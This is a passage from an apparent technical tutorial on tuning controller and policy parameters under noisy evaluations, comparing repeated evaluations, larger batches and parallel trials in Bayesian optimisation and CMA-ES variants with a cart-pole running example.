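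Set-up costs are another reason. Let a new setting cost $c$ episodes of set-up, as before. By the update formula, the reduction in variance per unit of cost is greatest when

$$m = \frac{\sigma}{s(\theta')}\sqrt{c}.$$

This holds for the variance at every setting, because $m$ appears only in their shared denominator. On a cart whose set-up counts as five episodes, the best length for an unexplored setting, where $s = \sigma = 20$, is about two episodes. Once the surrogate's uncertainty has fallen to 4 points, it is about 11. With no set-up, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one episode at a time.

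Repeats also help when some settings are noisier than others. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, warns that ignoring such heteroscedastic noise can lead to inaccurate uncertainty estimates and poor decisions. This kind of noise is likely in policy tuning. Dai and colleagues observe that good controller parameters probably produce consistent behaviour, while ineffective ones can make a robot behave very differently from run to run. Suppose the surrogate assumes a noise of 20 points everywhere, but one untried setting has a noise of 60. A lucky score of 60 points above the prior mean raises the prediction there by 30 points, when it should rise by only 6. The optimiser may then run many trials around a setting that just had one good run.

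Estimating the noise at a setting from its own scores requires repeating it, and an accurate estimate takes quite a few repeats. If the noise is normal, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of 141 percent with two episodes, 71 percent with five and 32 percent with 20. Many methods therefore fit a second surrogate to the estimated variances, so that neighbouring settings share information about noise too.

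Finally, repeats are useful when the differences between settings are small compared with the noise, as happens near the end of a search, when all the candidates are good. One episode then barely changes the surrogate, and Binois and Larson argue that so little information may not justify the computation needed to choose a new setting. Exact repeats also don't rely on the surrogate being right about how smoothly performance varies, as estimates based on neighbouring settings do.

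The benefit of each further repeat shrinks quickly. In the example, ten episodes at one setting reduce its uncertainty from 20 points to 6.0, and another 90 reduce it only to 2.0.

### TSSO and eTSSO: how many repeats per round?

The simplest rule is to evaluate every new setting the same number of times. TSSO (two-stage sequential optimisation), an algorithm from 2013, instead splits a fixed number of evaluations per round between two stages. The search stage uses expected improvement to choose a new setting and evaluates it several times. The evaluation stage distributes the remaining evaluations among the settings already tried, using optimal computing budget allocation, a method that favours settings that are hard to distinguish from the best. The evaluation stage's share grows as the search proceeds.

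The user still has to choose the allowance. Pedrielli, Wang and Ng (2020), in *An Extended Two-Stage Sequential Optimization Approach*, showed that the results depend heavily on this choice. In one test, TSSO had 300 evaluations to minimise a function of one parameter, starting from six settings. They ran 100 searches at each of several allowances from 10 to 50. A small allowance left the estimates noisy, while a large one left few rounds for exploration. At 50, the six initial settings used all 300 evaluations. The error neither rose nor fell steadily with the allowance, and they found no way to identify a good value without running the algorithm.

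Their extension, eTSSO, starts with a small allowance and increases it by the factor

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

after each round, where $\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance and $s^2$ is the surrogate's own uncertainty about the function. If the surrogate's uncertainty dominates, the allowance hardly grows and the search continues to explore. If noise dominates, it nearly doubles. Pedrielli and colleagues tested four ways of choosing where to measure the two variances. The table gives the average distance between the setting returned and the true optimum in a two-parameter problem, with both parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each figure is an average over 100 searches that started from ten settings.

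| Method | Low noise, 2,400 evaluations | High noise, 6,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| TSSO with a fixed allowance | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| eTSSO, both variances at the most-repeated setting | 0.0064 | 0.0085 |
| eTSSO, average noise and average uncertainty | 0.0034 | 0.0105 |
| eTSSO, noise at the incumbent, uncertainty at the most promising new setting | 0.0033 | 0.0125 |
| eTSSO, lowest noise and highest uncertainty | 0.0020 | 0.0335 |

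The last version, which increases its allowance most slowly, was the best at low noise, where exploration matters most, and by far the worst at high noise. An adaptive rule can therefore fail in the same way as a fixed number if it misjudges the noise. It can also repeat settings too often. An allowance that starts at 10 and grows by 90 percent per round exhausts a budget of 2,400 evaluations during the ninth round. In another high-noise test, TSSO with a fixed allowance of 240 did slightly but significantly better than eTSSO, with an average distance of 0.0723 compared with 0.0768. Pedrielli and colleagues knew that 240 was a good choice only because they had tried the alternatives.

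### BTS-RED: the same precision for every setting

BTS-RED, the method by Dai and colleagues that gives noisier settings more repeats, works in batches. Each round has a budget of $\mathbb{B}$ evaluations, which run in parallel. It fills the batch as follows:

1. It draws a random function from the surrogate's predictions, that is, one of the many possible functions consistent with the scores so far, and selects the setting where this function is highest. This is Thompson sampling.
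2. It assigns that setting $\lceil \sigma^2(\theta)/R^2 \rceil$ evaluations, where $\sigma^2(\theta)$ is the noise variance at the setting, $R^2$ is a target variance for the average, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has assigned the whole budget, then runs the batch and updates the surrogate with the averages.

Every average then has a noise variance of at most $R^2$. The choice of $R^2$ determines how many settings fit into a batch. Dai and colleagues derived an upper bound on the regret and found that it is smallest when

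$$R^2 = \sigma^2_{\max}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{B}} + 1}{\mathbb{B} - 1} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{B}} - 1},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest noise variance of any setting. The noisiest setting thus gets about $\sqrt{\mathbb{B}} - 1$ evaluations, or three in a batch of 16 and nine in a batch of 100.

The bound may be loose, so in the experiments they multiplied this $R^2$ by 0.2 or 0.3, which gives roughly three to five times as many repeats. Suppose the noise is 20 points at a typical setting and 60 at the noisiest. With batches of 50, the theoretical $R^2$ gives one evaluation at the typical setting and seven at the noisiest. The factor 0.3, which did best in almost all their tests, raises these to three and 21.

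When the noise variances are unknown, a second Gaussian process estimates them from the repeats, so each setting needs at least two evaluations. The method uses a cautious upper estimate in place of $\sigma^2(\theta)$, which leads it to use more evaluations on settings whose noise variance is uncertain.

The main baseline was Thompson sampling with the same batches but a fixed number of repeats. On an artificial function of one parameter, with batches of 50, the noise standard deviation varied from 1 to 45 percent of the function's range. One evaluation per setting did much worse than replication. Five per setting made fast progress at first but ended badly because the estimates were inaccurate, while 20 started slower and did better later. BTS-RED outperformed all of these. Each method returned the setting with the highest average score, which puts single evaluations at a disadvantage because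 a setting can win on one lucky score. Dai and colleagues also tried returning the setting with the best cautious estimate and got consistent results.

Dai and colleagues obtained similar results on more realistic problems. For one, they grew plants six times under each of 56 combinations of acidity and ammonium concentration, then used a model fitted to the leaf areas as the true function. BTS-RED found better growing conditions than the fixed-repeat baselines. It also did well when tuning a 12-parameter lunar-lander controller and a 14-parameter robot-pushing controller. Unlike the other problems, tuning an image classifier involved little noise. A rival method that evaluated every setting 50 times did very badly there, which they attribute to its testing too few settings.

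The rule bases the number of repeats on how noisy a setting is, not on how promising it is. A noisy setting can therefore receive many evaluations even if its first few scores are terrible. Dai and colleagues limit this waste by giving a setting at most half of the evaluations in a batch during the first half of the search.

*Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (Che, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two full reinforcement learning runs for each setting. It then adds more, up to 20, until an optimistic estimate for the setting is no better than a pessimistic estimate for the best earlier one. Che, Tseng and colleagues tested the method on stored results for 19 combinations of learning algorithm and task, with 512 settings each and 50 training runs per setting.

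With a fixed number of runs, 20 per setting worked better than two on Brax, a set of simulated robots, but worse on XLand-MiniGrid, a set of grid-world tasks. The adaptive method ranked best overall, although it did less well on the grid worlds. The objective in these searches rewarded a high average return and penalised variation between runs, so measuring the objective itself required repeats. A tuner who cares only about the average would probably need fewer repeats.

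### Binois and Larson: more repeats as the search narrows

Binois and Larson's method, OGPIT, sets the number of repeats based on the surrogate's uncertainty. It searches within a trust region, an area around the current best setting that grows when the search makes progress and can shrink when it doesn't. Narrowing the region helps to locate an optimum precisely, but it makes noise a bigger problem because the settings inside become more alike while the noise stays the same.

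Each round begins by fitting a Gaussian process to the settings nearest the centre of the region. Expected improvement then selects a new setting. The method gives it enough evaluations to reduce the surrogate's variance there by at least 20 percent, which by the update formula means

$$m \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{4\,s^2(\theta')}.$$

If the noise is 20 points, the rule requires only one evaluation while the surrogate's uncertainty is at least 10 points, but 25 at an uncertainty of 2 points and 100 at 1 point. The number of evaluations therefore rises automatically, up to a cap of 500, as the search approaches the optimum and the uncertainty shrinks.

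To guard against lucky scores, the method makes a new setting the centre only if its variance is at most four times that of the old centre, adding evaluations if needed. The region shrinks only if the variance of the surrogate's predictions across it is at least ten times the average uncertainty of those predictions, also measured as variance. Otherwise a failed step may be due to noise, and a smaller region would make the next step even harder to judge.

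Binois and Larson tested OGPIT on nine versions of standard functions and 36 least-squares problems. They ran 30 searches per problem, with up to 10,000(d + 1) evaluations for a problem with d parameters. They compared it with TuRBO, a trust-region optimiser; the standard Bayesian optimiser in the BoTorch library; and, on the standard functions only, SNOWPAC, which combines polynomial models with a Gaussian process. All three baselines evaluated each setting once. OGPIT's advantage over TuRBO grew with the noise, especially when the goal was a very precise solution. SNOWPAC improved fastest at first, but its progress levelled off as its computations grew and reached the ten-minute time limit.

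These comparisons don't isolate the effect of replication. TuRBO's design assumes exact scores, and OGPIT differs from the baselines in several other ways. A second test changed only how OGPIT repeats settings, using the same number of repeats throughout the search. OGPIT did worse because that number was too high early on and too low at the end.

Binois and Larson developed another version for problems with set-up costs. It considers up to two new settings at a time, with different numbers of repeats for each, and divides the expected benefit by the total cost. It then evaluates only the setting with more repeats. In a small example limited to ten evaluations, it chose two repeats when one evaluation cost as much as the set-up, six when it cost a tenth as much, and ten when it cost a thousandth as much.

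The motivating application was a quantum algorithm, where preparing a circuit takes 100 to 1,000 times as much effort as measuring it once. The table shows the average effort needed to get within 0.01 of the best value in a two-parameter problem, counting each preparation as 1 unit and each measurement as 0.001.

| Version of OGPIT | Distinct settings | Measurements | Measurements per setting | Total cost |
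|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement with the 20 percent rule | 119 | 10,832 | 91 | 130 |
| Cost-aware choice of repeats | 56 | 13,145 | 235 | 69 |

Averaged over only five searches, the cost-aware version made 21 percent more measurements but prepared fewer than half as many circuits, which reduced the cost by about 46 percent. On the standard functions, its advantage was large when set-up cost 10,000 times as much as an evaluation but disappeared at 100 times.

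### When one evaluation per setting is enough

The strongest argument against replication is that repeating a setting can't reveal a better one. Recent theory suggests that a search needs few repeats. In *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound on the simple regret when the noise variance is unknown and differs between settings. The number of repeats per setting that minimises this bound grows in proportion to $\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of evaluations, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 evaluations only doubles it. The best number of episodes per trial also grows logarithmically in random search with normally distributed values.

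With this many repeats, the bound shrinks about as fast as existing bounds for searches with known, constant noise. In this analysis, repeats serve mainly to estimate how noisy each setting is, so there is much less reason to repeat if the noise levels are already known or roughly the same everywhere. The theory describes how the number of repeats should grow, but not how many a particular search needs, which could be three or 30.

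Moosbauer compared optimisers that replicate with one that doesn't, using four test functions with 5 or 20 parameters. When the noise was constant, its standard deviation was between 5 and 50 percent of the spread in the function's values. More sophisticated replication strategies improved the results only in specific situations, especially with many parameters and high noise. The number of parameters probably matters because settings are further apart in a larger space, so results from neighbouring settings improve the surrogate's estimates less.

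One episode per setting is therefore a sensible default when set-up takes little time or compute, performance changes smoothly, and the noise is fairly even across settings and no larger than the differences between them. This default also requires a search small enough for the surrogate to handle every setting separately. The pilot described for random search, with 20 settings and five episodes each, can be used to check the noise level, but its variance estimates are rough, so they reveal only large differences in noise between individual settings.

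Even then, the best number of episodes per setting can change during the search. On the cart, single episodes are enough while the surrogate's uncertainty is 10 points or more. Once the search is comparing gains whose values are predicted to within 2 points, a single episode at a new setting reduces the variance there by only about 1 percent.

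## Should an evolution strategy measure its candidates better or take more steps?

A Bayesian optimiser keeps every score, so later trials nearby can correct for a lucky one. In each round, called a generation, an evolution strategy uses the scores to rank a group of settings and then discards the scores. Running each setting for several episodes can make the ranking more reliable, but the extra episodes could instead be used to run more generations.

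### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES draws $L$ candidate settings at a time from a normal distribution with a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix that determines its shape. It ranks the candidates by score and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half, with weights that depend only on rank. It then adjusts the step size and shape using the same ranking and the directions of recent moves.

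The default group size for $d$ parameters is $4 + \lfloor 3 \ln d \rfloor$, which gives eight candidates for the cart's four gains. The best four get weights of 0.53, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04 in the next move. If one lucky episode puts a mediocre candidate first, that candidate gets more than half of the weight.

### Why candidates near the threshold cost the most

Suppose that two candidates differ in true value by $\Delta$, that the noise in one episode has standard deviation $\sigma$ for both, and that each runs for $m$ episodes. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound that Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, give for the probability of ranking the pair in the wrong order becomes

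$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\,\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

Lowering the bound to a target $\delta$ takes $m = (4\sigma^2/\Delta^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ episodes per candidate. If the noise is normal and the target is 5 percent, about half as many episodes are enough. The table gives the exact values for the cart, where $\sigma$ is 20 points.

| True gap | Chance of wrong order, one episode each | Episodes each for a 5 percent chance |
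|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24% | 6 |
| 10 points | 36% | 22 |
| 5 points | 43% | 87 |
| 2 points | 47% | 542 |

Telling two candidates apart takes four times as many episodes when the gap between them is halved. CMA-ES selects the better half of its candidates, and those just above and just below the cutoff usually differ very little. In an example with six candidates from Thomaser (2024), *Algorithm design for mixed-integer black-box optimization problems with uncertainty*, the algorithm re-evaluated candidates until confidence intervals put each one clearly inside or outside the top three. This took 180 evaluations, 85 of them on the third- and fourth-ranked candidates. CMA-ES also needs the order within the top three, because it gives the top candidates unequal weights, and finding that order raised the total to 204.

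The gaps also shrink as the search approaches the optimum, because performance near a smooth peak falls with the square of the distance from it. When the centre is half as far away and the group half as wide, the gaps are a quarter as large, and each comparison takes 16 times as many episodes. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, derived the same inverse fourth-power law between episodes and distance for the noisy sphere, a test function that equals the squared distance from the optimum plus noise of constant strength.

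### How many generations the budget allows

If every candidate gets $m$ episodes, a budget of $B$ episodes allows

$$\left\lfloor \frac{B}{mL} \right\rfloor$$

generations. Many of Wang and Lu's experiments use 4,000 evaluations for 40 parameters, with groups of 15. That allows 266 generations at one evaluation per candidate, 53 at five and 26 at ten. Ten evaluations reduce the noise in each average by a factor of about three and the number of generations by a factor of ten.

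The lost generations matter because CMA-ES learns the step size and shape of its search distribution gradually. For 40 parameters, the covariance matrix has 820 independent entries, and 26 generations test only 390 settings. Much of the additional accuracy goes into separating candidates of nearly equal value, where a mistake does little direct harm.

### Weighting candidates by their chance of being among the best

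Noise still makes each move partly random, since the same group with different luck would have sent the centre somewhere else. Near a peak this randomness has a cost even if the moves are right on average. If $\theta'$ is the new centre, $\bar\theta$ its average over the noise, and $\alpha$ a lower limit on the curvature of the peak, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,v(\theta') \le v(\bar\theta) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta' - \bar\theta \rVert^2.$$

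Wang and Lu reduce the randomness without re-evaluating every candidate. Their method, probabilistic elite membership, replaces each candidate's weight with its average weight over all the rankings that noise could have produced. If the better half of the candidates share the weight equally, this average is proportional to the candidate's probability of being in that half.

Suppose a group has two candidates and the higher scorer gets all the weight. With a gap of 5 points and noise of 20, the better candidate scores higher 57 percent of the time. The standard rule moves the centre all the way to the higher scorer, which is the worse candidate 43 percent of the time. The probabilistic rule gives the better candidate a weight of 0.57 and the worse one 0.43, so it always moves the centre to the same point between them, whichever one scores higher. The average move is the same under both rules.

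Measuring these probabilities directly would take many repeats, so the practical version estimates them by simulation in each generation:

1. Evaluate every candidate once, then re-evaluate at most one whose weight is especially uncertain.
2. Subtract the median of the repeated scores from each of them, and add the resulting noise residuals to a pool that carries over from earlier generations.
3. Estimate the candidates' true values with a simple regression of score on position. Using the raw scores instead would count the noise twice.
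4. Add randomly drawn residuals to these estimates, rank the simulated scores, and record each candidate's weight. Repeat this 32 times and use the average weights.

The simulated rankings use no episodes. The one re-evaluation per generation reduces the number of generations from 266 to 250 with groups of 15. The reduction is proportionally larger with the cart's groups of eight, where 1,000 episodes allow 111 generations instead of 125.

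When Wang and Lu switched off the re-evaluations, the method still beat plain CMA-ES on 66 percent of 225 problems with unreliable rankings, so additional measurement is not the main source of the gain. The weights may not explain all of the gain either, because the regression in step 3 uses the whole group's scores to estimate each candidate's value, which is part of what a surrogate does.

The simulation also assumes that noise is independent between candidates. If candidates share random seeds, the noise common to all of them cannot change their ranking, and including it in the pool would make the ranking look less certain than it is.

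### When to switch the method off

If rankings are already reliable, spreading the weight over more candidates only makes selection less decisive. Wang and Lu therefore test the rankings first. They evaluate one group twice and compare the two ranks of each candidate, $r_i$ and $r_i'$:

$$P = \frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lvert r_i - r_i' \rvert.$$

$P$ is 0 if the two rankings agree, 0.5 if one reverses the other, and about 0.33 on average if they are unrelated. If $P$ is below 0.12, the search continues with plain CMA-ES; otherwise it uses the probabilistic weights. When true values and noise are both normal, $P = 0.12$ corresponds to noise about 0.4 times the spread of true values within the group. On the cart, if that spread and the noise are both 20 points, $P$ is about 0.23, so the search uses the probabilistic weights. The test takes $2L$ evaluations, or 16 of the cart's 1,000 episodes.

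Estimating the noise at a single setting can mislead, although it is simpler. In one experiment, the noise was zero at the starting point and grew with distance from it. Across 54 problems, a test of the noise at the starting point never triggered. The ranking test triggered in 49, and switching based on it led to the better result in 39.

### Test functions and control tasks

The main comparison covers 30 noisy functions from COCO, a standard benchmark collection. Each function has 15 variants and is tested with 10, 20 and 40 parameters. Each search had 200 evaluations per parameter. Six further tasks, with 50 searches each, are a linear control problem, two classifiers, a swinging pendulum and two versions of CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart.

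One of the competing methods was UH-CMA-ES, where UH stands for uncertainty handling. Hansen, Niederberger and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization*, designed it to choose the number of evaluations per candidate during the search. In each generation it re-evaluates a few candidates and checks how far their ranks change. If the ranks change too much, it multiplies that number by a fixed factor. The table shows how often Wang and Lu's switching method reached a better final result than each competing method.

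| Opponent | Test functions, won–lost | Six tasks, won–lost | Share won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, ten evaluations per candidate | 1,126–224 | 287–13 | 86% |
| CMA-ES, five evaluations per candidate | 1,067–283 | 240–58 | 79% |
| UH-CMA-ES | 1,086–264 | 190–109 | 77% |
| Probabilistic weights, never switched off | 820–530 | 134–158 | 58% |
| Plain CMA-ES | 726–575 | 139–153 | 54% |

The switching method beats repetition by a wide margin and plain CMA-ES by a narrow one. Its whole net advantage over plain CMA-ES comes from the test functions, which Wang and Lu also used to choose the 0.12 threshold. On those functions, its share of wins in decided comparisons grows with the number of parameters, from 52 percent at 10 parameters to 60 percent at 40. On the tasks, plain CMA-ES won 30–19 on standard CartPole and 33–17 on a digit classifier, while the switching method won 31–19 on both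 the linear control problem and the pendulum. Of these four results, only the digit classifier result is statistically significant.

Wang and Lu attribute the CartPole result to the task's stable rankings, which leave little for the probabilistic weights to improve. Even when the test correctly chooses plain CMA-ES, the test's evaluations don't contribute to the search unless they are reused as part of the first generation. In an experiment with a small neural network and noise-free scores, a version that reused them tied with plain CMA-ES in 48 of 50 searches.

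The comparison between plain CMA-ES and UH-CMA-ES is more informative for deciding whether to repeat evaluations. On the 15 functions with the least reliable rankings, with 40 parameters and 4,000 evaluations, plain CMA-ES had the lower median regret on 14 and tied on the other. Allowing UH-CMA-ES more re-evaluations made its results worse.

The benefit of the probabilistic weights depends heavily on the noise. With 100 evaluations per parameter and no switching, they beat plain CMA-ES in 68 percent of searches on those 15 functions, but in only 35 percent on the other 15. The benchmark gives little evidence about intermediate noise. Apart from one function that Wang and Lu set aside, $P$ was either at most 0.15 or at least 0.30. By the normal approximation, the noise was either less than about half the spread within a group or more than twice the spread. The cart has equal noise and spread,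 so it falls between these two ranges.

### Larger groups and smaller steps

Repeating evaluations averages the noise at each candidate, whereas using a larger group averages it across candidates. Researchers call the second approach implicit averaging. Each additional candidate contributes a different direction, and ranking errors partly cancel when CMA-ES averages the positions of the better half. Unlike exact repeats, new candidates also provide information about the function's shape.

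Kruisselbrink compared the two on ten noisy functions with 10 parameters and 10,000 evaluations, running every method 100 times. For each function, Kruisselbrink used preliminary experiments to choose the best number of repeats (between 2 and 14) and the best group size (between 40 and 100). The default group size was 10. The table shows median final values on three of the functions, where lower is better and the optimum is 0.

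| Function | Plain CMA-ES | Best number of repeats | UH-CMA-ES | Best group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Ellipsoid | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Rastrigin | 13.94 | 13.36 | 13.37 | 3.25 |

Larger groups ranked first on all ten functions. Part of the gain on Rastrigin is probably unrelated to noise, because that function has many local optima and a large group is less likely to get stuck in one. But larger groups also ranked first on the sphere, which has only one optimum. The result is specific to CMA-ES. Kruisselbrink also tested an older evolution strategy, in which two methods with adaptive repeats, including the UH scheme, did slightly better overall than larger groups.

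These results complicate the case for more generations. On the sphere, the best group size was 100, which left 100 generations instead of the default 1,000, and the best number of repeats was 12, which left 83. Both settings beat plain CMA-ES with about a tenth of the generations. With 1,000 evaluations per parameter, accuracy was evidently worth more than in Wang and Lu's shorter searches, and adding new candidates was a better way to get it than repeating evaluations. Wang and Lu did not test larger groups, so it is unclear how their weights would compare.

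The best group size varied between functions, so it is difficult to choose beforehand. *Noisy Optimization by Evolution Strategies With Online Population Size Learning* describes a method that re-evaluates some candidates to measure the noise, then adjusts the group size accordingly.

Smaller steps average the noise over successive generations. If the centre moves only a fraction of the way to the new weighted average, an unlucky ranking does less damage and later generations can correct it. Nomura, Akimoto and Ono (2023), in *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation*, adjust this fraction, the learning rate, to keep the updates' signal-to-noise ratio constant. CMA-ES then worked well on noisy functions at its default group size. The number of generations stays the same, but each makes less progress. In Wang and Lu's experiments, the learning rate for the centre could fall to about 0.04, and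 with 100 evaluations per parameter the method trailed on the functions with unreliable rankings.

### When repeats pay

Repeats become more attractive in very long searches. Once CMA-ES has learned a good step size and shape, further generations bring little if their rankings are mostly noise. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, derive the number of repeats from the expected progress of one generation. Their lower bound on that progress has the form

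$$G - \frac{H}{m},$$

where $G$ is the progress with exact scores and $H$ is what noise takes away at one evaluation per candidate. $H$ is proportional to the noise variance and inversely proportional to the group size, so larger groups reduce the need for repeats. Progress per evaluation is proportional to $(G - H/m)/m$, which is greatest at

$$m = \frac{2H}{G}.$$

At that value, noise still halves the progress that exact scores would allow, but reducing it further would take more evaluations than the extra progress justifies. If the bound is close to the truth, going from one evaluation per candidate to two is worthwhile only when one evaluation gives less than a third of the progress possible with exact scores.

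In practice, the algorithm measures the noise beforehand, estimates the slope and curvature from the current group, and smooths the resulting $m$ over generations. Dinu and colleagues tested it on ten artificial functions with 10 and 20 parameters, using groups of 100 and totals of 10 million to 1 billion evaluations. With 20 parameters and 10 million evaluations, it came within 0.00004 of the optimum in about 27 percent of runs. The version with adaptive learning rates did so in 14 percent, UH-CMA-ES in 9 percent, and a version with adaptive group size in none.

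The noise in one evaluation had a standard deviation of 1 to 10, at least 25,000 times the target error. With one evaluation per candidate, 10 million evaluations would allow 100,000 generations, so there were plenty of steps available. The new algorithm also weights candidates by the size of their scores instead of by rank, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this change from that of the repeats. With 20 parameters and 1 billion evaluations, UH-CMA-ES was about as likely as the new algorithm to reach errors of 0.00001 and 0.000001, but less likely at almost all other error levels. Dinu and colleagues warn that their formula can set the number of repeats too high when noise is high.

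In *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise*, Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa (2024) split each candidate's evaluations into two halves, compute a separate update from each half, and adjust the number of evaluations to keep the correlation between the two updates near a target. This avoids estimating slope and curvature and, like UH-CMA-ES, directly measures whether noise is changing the moves.

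Adapting the number of repeats during the search can also suit a controller that has to keep working while the search runs. Hansen and colleagues used UH-CMA-ES to tune feedback controllers on an experimental gas turbine combustor. Conditions were highly unsteady, so a number of repeats chosen at the start could easily have become wrong later.

The cart has 1,000 episodes for four gains, or 250 per parameter, which is much closer to Wang and Lu's searches than to those of Dinu and colleagues. One episode per candidate is therefore a sensible starting point, even though the noise is as large as the spread of true values. If the centre keeps wandering without improvement while much of the budget remains, the first thing to try is more candidates per generation, which need not take longer if they can all run at once. Repeats are worth considering when the aim is to tell apart gains whose performance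 differs by a small fraction of the noise, and when the budget would still allow hundreds of generations.

Set-up overhead shifts this balance towards more episodes per candidate, because repeating a setting does not require setting it up again. If setting up each candidate uses as much of the budget as five episodes, a generation of eight candidates with one episode each takes the equivalent of 48 episodes, and the budget allows 20 generations. With five episodes per candidate, a generation takes the equivalent of 80 episodes, and the budget still allows 12 generations. Without set-up overhead, going from one episode to five would reduce the number of generations from 125 to 25.

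## What does running trials in parallel save, and what does it cost?

Extra machines can run several episodes of one trial at once, so each new setting can still be chosen using the results of all earlier trials. They can also run several trials at once, but then each setting is chosen without knowing the results of the others running at the same time.

### A thousand episodes on 50 machines

Suppose the tuner has 50 copies of the cart simulator and wants to run 20 episodes on each of 50 settings. The 1,000 episodes take at least 20 episode-lengths, or 10 minutes, however the tuner arranges them, but the arrangement determines how often the optimiser can use results from finished trials. In the table, a wave (many papers call it a batch) is a group of trials that start together and all finish before the tuner chooses more settings. The last column assumes preparing a machine for a new setting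 takes five episode-lengths.

| Plan | Elapsed time, in episode-lengths | Updates between trials | Elapsed time with set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 trials at once, one per machine | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Five waves of ten trials | 20 | 4 | 45 |
| Ten waves of five trials | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| Two trials at a time | 25 | 24 | 150 |
| One trial at a time | 50 | 49 | 300 |

Running one trial at a time leaves 30 machines idle. If the trials run in five waves of ten, each trial can spread its episodes over five machines, so each wave takes as long as four episodes. The search then takes no longer than running all 50 trials at once, and the optimiser can use earlier results to choose the trials in the last four waves.

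The search can make more updates if a trial may continue into the next round. When a setting needs 12 evaluations but only seven places are left, Dai and colleagues run seven immediately and the other five at the start of the next round. On the 50 machines, each round would hold two and a half trials, and the search would still take 20 episode-lengths, but with 19 updates.

Set-up time reverses the ranking, because a trial spread over more machines has to be set up more times. The optimiser's calculations also add a delay at every update. Running all of a trial's episodes at once removes the chance to stop it after a few bad ones, a conflict discussed in a later section. Training runs are harder to split because each change to the policy builds on the one before, so speeding up a search over them usually requires running whole trials in parallel.

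### Choosing several settings without their scores

An optimiser that always picks the setting with the highest expected improvement would pick the same setting ten times for a batch of ten, so it needs some way to spread out its choices.

*Joint expected improvement* scores a whole group of settings by how much the best of them should beat the incumbent. Frazier gives it for $q$ settings as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \max_{i=1,\dots,q} v(\theta_i) - v_{\text{best}}\big)\Big],$$

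where $v_{\text{best}}$ is the incumbent's value. Suppose the surrogate predicts that two settings are exactly as good as the incumbent, with an uncertainty of 10 points each. Either one alone has an expected improvement of 4.0 points. Together they have 4.9 points if their values have a correlation of 0.9, and 6.8 points if they are uncorrelated. The criterion therefore favours settings that differ from each other. The difficulty is finding the best group, since ten settings of four gains mean optimising 40 numbers at once.

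*Placeholder scores* avoid this. The optimiser chooses the settings one after another, and after each choice it fills in a temporary score, usually the surrogate's prediction. This score leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the uncertainty nearby. In the cart example, a pending trial of 20 episodes at an unexplored setting lowers the uncertainty from 20 points to 4.4 at that setting, and to 9.6 at a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9. The optimiser is then likely to choose its next setting elsewhere.

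Treating a prediction as a real score can make the search overconfident. In *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026) instead draw the placeholders at random from the surrogate's distribution, including noise. Google's tuning service uses placeholders only to calculate uncertainty and predicts scores from finished trials alone (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*). When new results have arrived, it usually chooses the setting with the highest optimistic estimate. Until more results arrive, it chooses each further setting by looking for the greatest uncertainty within the region where good scores still seem possible.

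*Thompson sampling*, which Dai and colleagues use to fill their batches, needs no placeholders. Each machine makes its own random draw from the surrogate, so the settings usually differ. The machines don't need to coordinate, but two of them can still choose nearly the same setting.

Sugiura and colleagues compared these methods with 4, 8 and 16 trials per wave, repeating every search 100 times. The random placeholders did about as well as the ordinary ones. With the PIMS acquisition function, the random placeholders matched or beat joint expected improvement in every test. Thompson sampling often did worse, probably because it explored too much. The tests had little or no noise, at most about 3 percent of the spread in true values, so they show how well the methods spread out their settings but not how well the methods handle unreliable scores.

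### Waiting for the whole wave or refilling machines

If every episode lasts exactly 30 seconds, all machines finish together and none sits idle. But training runs can vary in length, and so can episodes that end when the pendulum falls. Suppose ten machines run trials that last between 10 and 30 minutes, with every length equally likely. A trial takes 20 minutes on average, but the longest of ten averages about 28, so a tuner who waits for all ten to finish before starting more leaves the machines idle 29 percent of the time. Starting a new trial on each machine as soon as it is free would complete about 41 percent more trials in the same time. The difference is larger when a few trials run extremely long.

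If each of ten machines is refilled as soon as it finishes a trial, nine trials are always pending when the optimiser chooses the next setting. In waves of ten, no trials are pending when it chooses the first setting and nine are pending when it chooses the last, an average of 4.5. Refilling therefore allows more trials but gives the optimiser less information for each choice, and which effect matters more depends on how much trial lengths vary.

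All the selection methods above also work with refilling. For joint expected improvement, Frazier describes keeping the pending settings fixed and optimising only the new ones. Stopping rules can also work without waiting, as asynchronous successive halving does in the next section. A risk particular to policies is that if bad controllers fail quickly, their scores come back first, and the optimiser chooses its next settings based mostly on failures while the better controllers are still running.

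### What pending trials cost

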